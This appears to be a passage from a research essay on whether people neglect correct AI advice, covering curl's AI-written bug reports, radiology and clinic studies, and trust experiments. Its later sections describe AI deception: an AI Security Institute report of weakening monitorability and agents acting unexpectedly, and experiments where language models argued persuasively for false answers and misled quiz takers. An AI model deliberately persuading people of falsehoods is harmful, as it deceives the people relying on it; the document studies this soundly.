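Stenberg had little reason at the time to trust AI-written reports. In a May 2025 post that OSnews reprinted, he wrote that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. Reporters would now have to say whether they had used AI, and curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. Neither measure helped much. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and that a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.

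But the curl team kept reading reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how its seven members started assessing each one as soon as it arrived and replied, on average, within the hour. In August 2025, a Google team that uses an AI agent to find flaws sent curl an accurate report. The next month, an outside researcher sent a list of more than 200 potential problems, found mostly with an AI tool, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from it. If they had responded to only 5 per cent of reports because only 5 per cent had been valid, they would probably have missed most of these problems.

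They ended the rewards instead. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the programme would close at the end of January 2026, and in slides from February Stenberg put slop at 30 to 70 per cent of submissions. When curl returned to its usual reporting platform in March, the slop had almost stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes about twice as many reports as in 2025, with 15 or 16 per cent confirmed as vulnerabilities and many more identifying ordinary bugs. Stenberg credited better AI tools rather than anything curl had done. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him.

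In June the maintainer of Little CMS, a colour-management library, complained in *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) about a lot of noise over a flaw that nobody could exploit and that he had already fixed. In October Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme because so many automated reports were invalid, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026).

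The number of false alarms also depends on what the alarm is supposed to detect. In November 2026 an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and found one completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 11 per cent of the reports were right as warnings of vulnerabilities, and 91 per cent as warnings of bugs. The team had recently raised its threshold for minor vulnerabilities, which lowered the first figure. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality, but he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. People may therefore switch off even a mostly correct alarm if its findings hardly matter.

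On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that two leading AI scanners had nothing more to report on curl. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that his company then ran its own scanner, which had produced 29 reports by the next day. Six of the flaws it found became published vulnerabilities. Fort is advertising a product, but those six vulnerabilities show that curl still had flaws when the other two scanners had nothing more to report.

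### Whether maintainers lost real reports

Stenberg's posts do not describe any genuine report that curl lost to distrust, but some losses would have left no trace. He had expected that ending the rewards would put off some skilled researchers, and nobody can count any reports they never sent. Curl also accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) mentions that Stenberg ignored one report sent to him by email. No emergency followed, though he admitted that he could not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage. An emergency was unlikely, since curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023, according to *The pressure* (2026).

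By late October about ten new reports a day were arriving, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Curl responded by making reports of low and medium severity public so that outsiders could help assess them, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). When opponents of AI urged him to ignore AI-written reports, Stenberg refused in *ignore the slop* (2026), arguing that the reports were typically accurate, though far too long, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI had found it would leave curl's users exposed.

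A maintainer who sorts security reports for Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, reacted differently. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), he writes that he used to be too trusting and now demands far more before he accepts a report. He would "rather push back too hard than let another false positive through". He also pays much more attention once he realizes he is dealing with a human. His stricter standard comes from experience, and a good enough argument can still persuade him, but he may well reject some correct reports.

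In a larger study, *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 121,000 bug reports that 101 open-source projects had received since the start of 2024, and identified 396 in which an AI had discovered the bug. Maintainers confirmed about a quarter of these, rejected about an eighth and reached no clear verdict on the other 62 per cent. Fewer than one in five got a reply within 30 days. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 71 had neither a verdict nor a comment.

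About two thirds of the AI-discovered reports that got a clear verdict were valid. If only a third of the 71 silently closed reports described real bugs, more than 20 correct warnings led to no visible action, though maintainers may have fixed some without comment.

This looks like disuse, but suspicion of AI may not be the cause. Compared with similar reports without known AI involvement, maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report when a person had run into the bug and used AI to help diagnose or report it, and 0.93 fewer when an AI had discovered the bug. Someone who distrusted all AI involvement would have neglected both kinds of report. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI-discovered bugs get less attention because they are usually found by reading code, so no user has been affected, and because there may be nobody to answer questions.

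They also submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs, each with a tested demonstration and a person who took responsibility for it. Maintainers accepted 37 and rejected two. The bugs came from fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it fails, so they were easier to demonstrate than most. Even so, maintainers were willing to act on AI findings that they could check.

Some maintainers seem to judge proposed code changes by appearance. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had called slop and found that many of their reasons were subjective, including that a change looked like AI's work. Judging this way is closer to blanket suspicion, although a maintainer who has read hundreds of bad AI submissions may have learned to recognise them.

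A project may turn away outside vulnerability reports for reasons other than distrust. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) writes that when he led security for the Go programming language, he taught new colleagues that they could not ignore vulnerability reports as they could other feedback. He now thinks this may no longer hold, because maintainers can run the same AI tools themselves and the hard part is working out which findings are real. A project would lose little by refusing outside reports if it ran these tools itself, but if it didn't, it would cut off its warnings about vulnerabilities.

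### Earned distrust and distrust held in advance

Research on false alarms supports the view that people who distrust a source sometimes discount its correct warnings, and the accidents show how serious a missing warning can be. The research gives much less reason to think that general suspicion of AI has the same effect. In nearly all of the studies, people distrusted a source after it had performed badly. The matching experiments suggest that this distrust would ease if the source's record improved, whereas blanket suspicion, by definition, would persist.

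Experiments in which people reject an aid with a good record are more relevant. Dzindolet and colleagues describe studies in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, then saw a computer's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own correct answers or the computer's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the computer had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own.

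The computer's record did not justify this disuse, but only 23 per cent of participants in one of the experiments said they made their choice because they trusted the computer less than themselves. The timing of the advice seems to have mattered too. When students in a similar experiment saw the computer's answer before giving their own, they erred on 27 per cent of the pictures it got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right, so over-reliance was the bigger problem. Any general distrust of computers was evidently too weak to cause disuse in both settings.

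The curl case suggests how the two kinds of distrust might differ. Stenberg closed the reward programme, and about three months later he was praising the quality of AI-written reports, because he was reading them. In October he noted that many users still believed curl was overwhelmed by made-up reports, half a year after those had practically stopped. Some of the people who told him to ignore AI reports objected to AI on ethical grounds, which better accuracy would not address. This is one man's account of his critics, so it can't show how common such attitudes are.

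Distrust that was justified at first can also persist after the system improves. An operator who dismisses an alarm without checking it often never learns whether it was right, so she may go on relying on a record that is years out of date. The maintainers who closed 71 AI-discovered reports without comment are in this position if they never looked at the code. Someone who distrusts AI in advance has the same problem from the first warning, unless someone else checks the warnings and tells her the results.

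## How professionals use correct AI advice

Blanket suspicion should be easiest to see when professionals work with an AI that has a good record, because a history of false alarms can't explain why they ignore it. Several recent studies have found people neglecting correct advice from such systems, but suspicion is only one possible reason. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) finds that people may underuse good AI because they can't see how it works, want to keep control or distrust the institutions behind it. The survey also finds that people over-rely on poor AI. Overconfidence, lack of time and mistakes with probabilities can also lead people to neglect correct advice.

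### An accurate AI that did not help radiologists

The most detailed evidence comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

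In every round of the experiment, the radiologists saw the X-ray. Depending on the round, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not use. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

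Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them.

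Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18 per cent, so they did not ignore the AI. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent, which shows they could use extra information.

The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information would not reduce a perfect reasoner's average accuracy, because she could disregard it.

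### Automation neglect and double-counting

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own readings. Their model works with odds, so a probability of 20 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to give this prediction if the patient has the condition than if they don't. The exponents b and d are the weights the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence and to her own reading. A perfect reasoner would set both to 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which is called automation neglect. The opposite error is automation bias.

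The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of having a condition, and the AI then makes a prediction that is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If all of that evidence is new to her, her odds should rise from 0.25 to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. With the estimated weights, her probability rises only to 34 per cent.

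A radiologist whose only mistake is automation neglect adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but too little, so she still does better with the AI than without it. Automation neglect alone therefore can't explain why uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 40 per cent because of a faint shadow. The AI's estimate is 30 per cent, three times the usual rate, so she takes it as further evidence of disease. With the weights estimated for the radiologists, she moves up to about 50 per cent. But the AI's figure probably reflects the same shadow, which she has already counted, and it is lower than hers. She should have stayed at 40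 per cent or come down. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that this mistake can make people's decisions worse with an AI's help than without it.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how double-counting should affect them:

| Expected effect of double-counting | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
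| Moves her the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel out, which fits the finding of no average gain.

If the radiologists had given the AI more weight, they would have gained more from its confident predictions, but they would also have moved further in the wrong direction whenever they double-counted. To solve the problem, they needed to work out how much of the AI's evidence was new.

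Because the radiologists combined the evidence so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they and the AI should mostly work on separate cases. In calculations for one type of finding, the best policy was for the AI to decide the cases where it was confident and for radiologists to decide most of the rest without seeing its prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, the best policy involved radiologists in only 51 per cent of cases.

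### Whether the radiologists distrusted the AI

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 because they underrated it or because they reasoned badly from a fair opinion of it. One of the researchers, Alex Moehring, told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people who neglect an AI are acting as if it were less accurate than it is. But in a survey at the end, only 16 per cent of the radiologists called the AI inaccurate, and 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. Of the 104 who commented on it, 57 described it as helpful.

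The radiologists' behaviour doesn't fit blanket suspicion well either. Someone who distrusted all AI output would hardly have moved their estimates towards it, or become more worried about a patient because of an uncertain prediction. The radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which they might not have done if fear of being sued were driving their behaviour. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation too.

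Overconfidence may have played a part. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Martin which found that radiologists gained more from the AI if they had a more realistic view of their own accuracy. People also often give too little weight to new information, whatever its source. The experiment did not present any of the AI's predictions as a colleague's, so it could not separate this habit from distrust of machines.

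### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

A second experiment did separate overconfidence from doubts about the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked untrained people recruited online to judge whether statements were true, so the results may not carry over to professionals. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and learned the correct answer after each judgement.

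When the AI was confident, the participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. According to Krass, they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. The researchers compared judgements made with and without the AI's estimate. They found that people gave the AI roughly the right weight but gave too much weight to their own evidence, which explained almost all of their neglect of its advice.

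For example, suppose the AI gives a statement an 80 per cent chance of being true, but a fact-checker's own search suggests it is false. If her searches are right 60 per cent of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's, she should still think the statement 73 per cent likely to be true. If she wrongly believes her searches are right 90 per cent of the time, she will put it at 31 per cent and reject good advice, even though she doesn't distrust the AI.

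To correct this mistake, she needs to learn how often she is wrong herself. Neither a warning about AI errors nor praise for the AI's accuracy would teach her that. The mistake also does more harm as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, even the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

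But fact-checking doesn't always lead people to under-rely on AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to rate the accuracy of sentences written by another AI. They over-relied on the assistant when it showed its verdict and a confidence score, but not when it showed only search results and passages of evidence. How a system presents its advice can evidently matter as much as people's general attitude to AI.

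### Quiz teams

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players, who have good reason to be confident in their own knowledge. The players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then decided whether to change its own. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent.

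The teams made few errors of either kind. When they were wrong and an AI was right, they missed the chance for help 3.9 per cent of the time. When they were right, an AI misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. Given how often each situation arose, that comes to roughly 15 missed chances and 7 cases of being misled per 1,000 questions. Every question in this part was worth ten points, so the teams lost about twice as many points to under-reliance as to over-reliance.

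The most striking failure occurred when one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer. In those cases, the team missed the correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Suspicion of AI does not explain this, because the team was rejecting one AI while taking the other's agreement as confirmation. Gor and colleagues attribute the failure to confirmation bias, which particularly affected highly skilled teams because they were overconfident in their first answers. One strong team under-relied on AI, while a weak team over-relied on it.

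In another part of the game, the AIs could answer by themselves, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team did so after its AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Teams based their decisions to mute mainly on recent accuracy, and eight of the nine scored more points than they would have without muting. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. Teams muted too late in 73 per cent of cases and too early in 18 per cent, but the early decisions were further from the ideal moment.

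Teams continued to see a muted AI's suggestions in the discussion part of the game, so a team could distrust an AI's judgement about when to answer and still use its knowledge. In Lee and See's terms, this distrust has high specificity, which makes it the opposite of blanket suspicion.

These players worked in better conditions than most overseers have. They had time to talk, saw the AIs' reasoning and soon found out who was right. They also got better with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later.

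### Unheeded warnings in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, provides an example closer to real oversight. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a clinician's notes for mistakes. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits.

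*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's audit of 100 of these cases. The feedback scored 4 or 5 out of 5 in 85 of them, and none of it was unsafe. But the reviewers noted many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct and useful feedback.

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that it ran in the background throughout each visit. It now gives one of three signals:

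- Green: a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow: a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red: a pop-up for serious safety problems, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

While testing the new version, Penda found several practical reasons why clinicians might disregard good advice. If the feedback arrived after a clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, changing them was awkward. Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard. In one early version, acknowledging an alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, causing a series of inappropriate pop-ups.

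Korom and colleagues then compared clinicians with and without the new version across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Clinicians with the tool avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Several of the paper's authors work for Penda or OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

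The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Over the study, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger a red signal. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed the signs of a baby's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

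If blanket suspicion had been the main reason for the neglect, better timing and fewer needless alerts should not have helped much. Penda also tried to win clinicians over, which complicates this argument because some may have become less suspicious. But all the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75 per cent called the improvement substantial.

### A randomised trial of the same tool

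In a later trial, clinicians still disregarded some sound warnings. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

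The panel rated 82 of the alerts below "mostly safe and appropriate." Even if clinicians rejected all 82, they must also have rejected at least 150 sound ones. The panel considered 42 alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so at most 42 could have misled clinicians. In this sample, rejecting good alerts was therefore at least three times as common as following bad ones.

That comparison covers only red alerts, so it cannot detect any cases of overtrust in which a clinician relied on a green tick when the AI had missed a serious problem. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each error did.

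The panel considered clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. At most 232 of those decisions could have been outright rejections, so in at least 484 cases the clinician followed the advice at least in part. Blanket suspicion explains this poorly, because a clinician who distrusts all AI output has little reason to follow even part of its advice.

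Workload is a more plausible explanation, although the trial did not test it. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and acting on an alert could mean asking more questions or ordering another test. In a separate evaluation that Agweyu and colleagues cite, clinical officers described the tool as a useful aid that left them in control. Suspicion may still explain some of the rejected alerts, since nobody recorded the reasons case by case.

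The trial doesn't show whether neglecting the tool's advice hurt patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use of its advice may have reduced any benefit to patients.

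### People who trusted AI too much

Other recent experiments found far more overtrust than neglect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. The students read beforehand that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

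In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, students who disagreed with it switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The numbers are small, and the difference between these two rates was not statistically significant. Still, over-reliance was clearly the bigger problem despite the general warning, since students rejected correct advice in 19 per cent of cases but gave up a correct answer in 61 per cent of the cases where the AI argued against it.

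The students learned the correct answer after each conversation, which helped them adjust. By the fourth conversation, they sided with the assistant that was always right in 95 per cent of disagreements, and with the one that was always wrong in 35 per cent. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers in later experiments, people no longer learned to tell the assistants apart. They followed a consistently wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time and a helpful one 38 per cent.

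Self-confidence may partly explain why the students differed from the radiologists. The students' first answers were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and the less confident they were, the more easily the AI persuaded them. Radiologists have years of training in the task and good reason to think they can do it. A general suspicion of AI would not explain why the radiologists neglected its advice while the students deferred to it.

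Two experiments compared AI with human sources directly. In one of them, the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The AI may have argued better, so the difference doesn't prove that people favoured it because it was an AI.

The other experiment removed that difference by changing only the stated source of the grade. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that researchers showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some teachers believed a colleague had given the grade, and others believed an AI had. Both groups corrected lenient grades about equally often, but teachers were significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident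 with technology deferred the most.

The teachers overruled harsh grades less often when they came from an AI than when they came from a colleague. A harsh grade resembles an AI warning, because both are judgements that something is wrong, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if the AI label made professionals suspicious of such judgements. However, every grade in the experiment was wrong, so the results do not show whether the label would lead teachers to reject a correct one.

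## The case for suspicion when an AI may be manipulating its listener

The radiologists and clinicians who neglected sound advice were using systems that, as far as anyone knew, had no reason to mislead them. Fear of manipulation changes the problem, because a deceptive AI could build up a good record on purpose. This allows a serious argument for blanket suspicion:

1. An AI may have aims at odds with those of the person it advises.
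2. It may be better at persuading her than she is at judging what it tells her.
3. She therefore cannot tell its honest messages from its dishonest ones.
4. So she should give its messages no weight.

Each premise has a lot in its favor, and none requires the AI to be wrong very often. The argument is weakest at its last step, because a person who cannot tell honest messages from dishonest ones may still learn something from them.

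### Where an AI's aims may differ from its listener's

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier AI models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. They add that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Agents have behaved in unintended ways in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

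An AI with no aims of its own can also work against its listener by serving its owner's aims. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer of the health insurer could be justified in distrusting her risk score even if the company has never overcharged anyone, for instance because she can't see how the system produced it. They add that reasons to distrust AI typically arise where the system has no bad intentions.

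They also borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who used "risk" for harm that may follow from a person's own decisions and "danger" for harm that comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk by using the system, while the customer, who had no say, faces a danger. On Luhmann's view it makes little sense to ask her for trust, since trust requires a choice. The operator at the water plant is somewhere in between, because her employer chose the AI but she chooses whether to act on its warnings.

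Distrust can also help people think. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments by Schul and others in which distrust led people to think of ideas that conflicted with a message, and distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations where routine strategies failed. An overseer whose AI has started to deceive her is surely in such a situation.

But this kind of healthy distrust depends on knowing who gains from a false message and which kind of error benefits them. The insurer gains when its risk scores are too high. The customer would have little reason to doubt a low score from the same system, because the company would lose money by understating her risk. If she distrusted high and low scores equally, she would be ignoring the incentive that justified her distrust.

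### How well AI argues for true and false answers

The fear that AI can talk people into false beliefs has experimental support. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and rewarded them for being right. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers who chatted knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

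People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. The others did better or worse depending on what their partner argued for:

| Persuader | Right answers when it argued for the truth | Right answers when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a falsehood. Both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, people scored 75.3 per cent alone, 83.6 per cent with truthful persuasion and 57.8 per cent with deceptive persuasion.

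On these figures, whether people would have scored better by ignoring the AI depends on how often it argues for the truth. If Claude does so half the time, its listeners average about 68.8 per cent, slightly less than people who took the quiz alone. Listening to Claude raises the average score once it argues for the truth on more than about 55 per cent of questions, while for DeepSeek the threshold is about 68 per cent. If Claude argued for the truth nine times in ten, its listeners would gain more than 9 percentage points on average.

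Blanket suspicion is therefore a reasonable policy towards an AI that lies about half the time, at least for people who respond to it as these quiz takers did. Towards a mostly honest AI, it does more harm than good. The break-even figures may make suspicion look slightly better than it is, because people who already get 70 per cent right have less room to improve than to get worse. Both models are also old, and a more persuasive one would probably help its listeners more when honest and harm them more when not.

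Listeners who ignore the AI also lose whatever good its persuasion can do. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

The quiz takers also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude started out about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because it became less successful at arguing for wrong answers. Its success at arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. If the quiz takers had simply become more suspicious, its success with both should have fallen.

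Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it. They had sided with Claude 72.6 per cent of the time before that happened, and 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards. Quiz takers who caught a human persuader in the same way hardly changed their behaviour. The analysis was not planned in advance, so it is only suggestive, but an AI seems to lose more influence than a person does when a listener catches it in a falsehood.

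Part of Claude's advantage seems to have come from its confident style. It used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more than the human persuaders did, and its contributions averaged 70 words to their 14. A listener could learn to discount that style, but a deceptive AI could just as easily drop it.

### Arguments that sound right whether or not they are

A persuasive AI is more of a worry if people can't count on eventually spotting a false argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explains why he doesn't expect to always spot one. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's wildly unorthodox history of the ancient world and thought it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped. Their theories contradicted each other, yet each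 seemed practically proven, so he concluded that he must be a poor judge of arguments in that field. He now accepts what archaeology professors believe and refuses to let clever arguments change his mind.

Bayes' rule supports him. A convincing argument should change somebody's opinion only if true arguments convince them more often than false ones:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing given true) / P(convincing given false)

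If a listener finds 90 per cent of the true arguments in a field convincing, and also 90 per cent of the false ones, then being convinced by an argument shouldn't change the odds he gives to its being true. An AI that could argue equally well for anything might put everyone in this position on every subject. This is probably the best reason to think that people can't tell an AI's honest messages from its dishonest ones.

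Alexander, however, limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other matters. Even in those fields, he relies on the professors. He also sees a drawback to the policy. In his view, only the few people who still take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Many warnings make this kind of claim, as when the AI tells the operator at the water plant not to trust a sensor she takes for granted.

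His policy is also about arguments, and she doesn't need the AI's argument. She may be unable to judge its reasons for thinking that the sensor has drifted, and may be right to ignore them, but she can still test the water.

### How people check speakers and claims

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) are more hopeful about what listeners can do. They use the title phrase for the mental checks by which people judge whether to believe a speaker and a claim. They first argue that deception is a bigger problem than error, which favours suspicion. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we don't, so we might do well to trust their competence blindly, but their interests rarely match ours exactly.

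Even so, they describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust rather than of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to collide with them, and they can safely do so because everyone casually watches where the others are going. This usually takes almost no effort, but people pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant must be competent and well-meaning, and both can vary with the subject and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is usually a reliable source on Japanese prints, but she deserves less trust if she is trying to sell a print herself. Such fine judgements take effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker. Blanket suspicion of AI would be an extreme case of this shortcut.

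Judging a message by its source has serious limits. Sperber and colleagues review research showing that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. Written messages from an AI lack even these unreliable behavioural cues. Paaßen and colleagues doubt that the mechanisms people have developed for spotting dishonesty in each other can play a major role with AI.

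Other checks concern the content of a claim, and these can work no matter how untrustworthy the speaker is. A logical proof is equally valid whoever gives it. A person who says in French that he can speak a little French has shown that it is true. More often, listeners compare a claim with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they have to lose some confidence in either the speaker or their own belief, whichever they trusted less.

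A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons, and the listener can then accept the conclusion because it follows from things she already believes, without having to take the speaker's word for it. That is why Sperber and colleagues think a speaker is better off with a vigilant listener than with one who rejects everything. But a skilled manipulator would also try to persuade a vigilant listener this way.

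Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, thinks people now reject good information more often than they accept bad information. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that this rejection is the main problem. People who refuse vaccines or believe in a stolen election have all heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it. He thinks vigilance exists mainly to let people accept more of what they are told. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other and generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans can rely on what others tell them because they check it.

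*Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) supports Mercier's view that people err towards scepticism. The review combined results from 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news items. On average, people rated true news well above false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Public warnings about false content may make them more sceptical still.

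The scepticism showed up when news favoured the other political side, but there was no evidence of it when news favoured the reader's own. If people treat AI warnings the same way, they may doubt only the unwelcome ones.

The false news items differed from AI advice, though, because fact-checkers had already identified them as false and nobody had written them to fool a particular reader who could ask questions. Claude misled many people when it argued with them directly in the quiz, and so did the AI adviser that argued with students about reasoning questions. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried about AI persuasion, but also that he didn't know much about language models. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that people are gullible in general, but a weaker reason to think they can handle an AI built to persuade them.

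*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) treats too much and too little vigilance towards AI as errors in where a person sets her threshold for believing it. On this account, someone who responds to persuasive AI only by trusting it less ends up with fewer true beliefs as well as fewer false ones, because she is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

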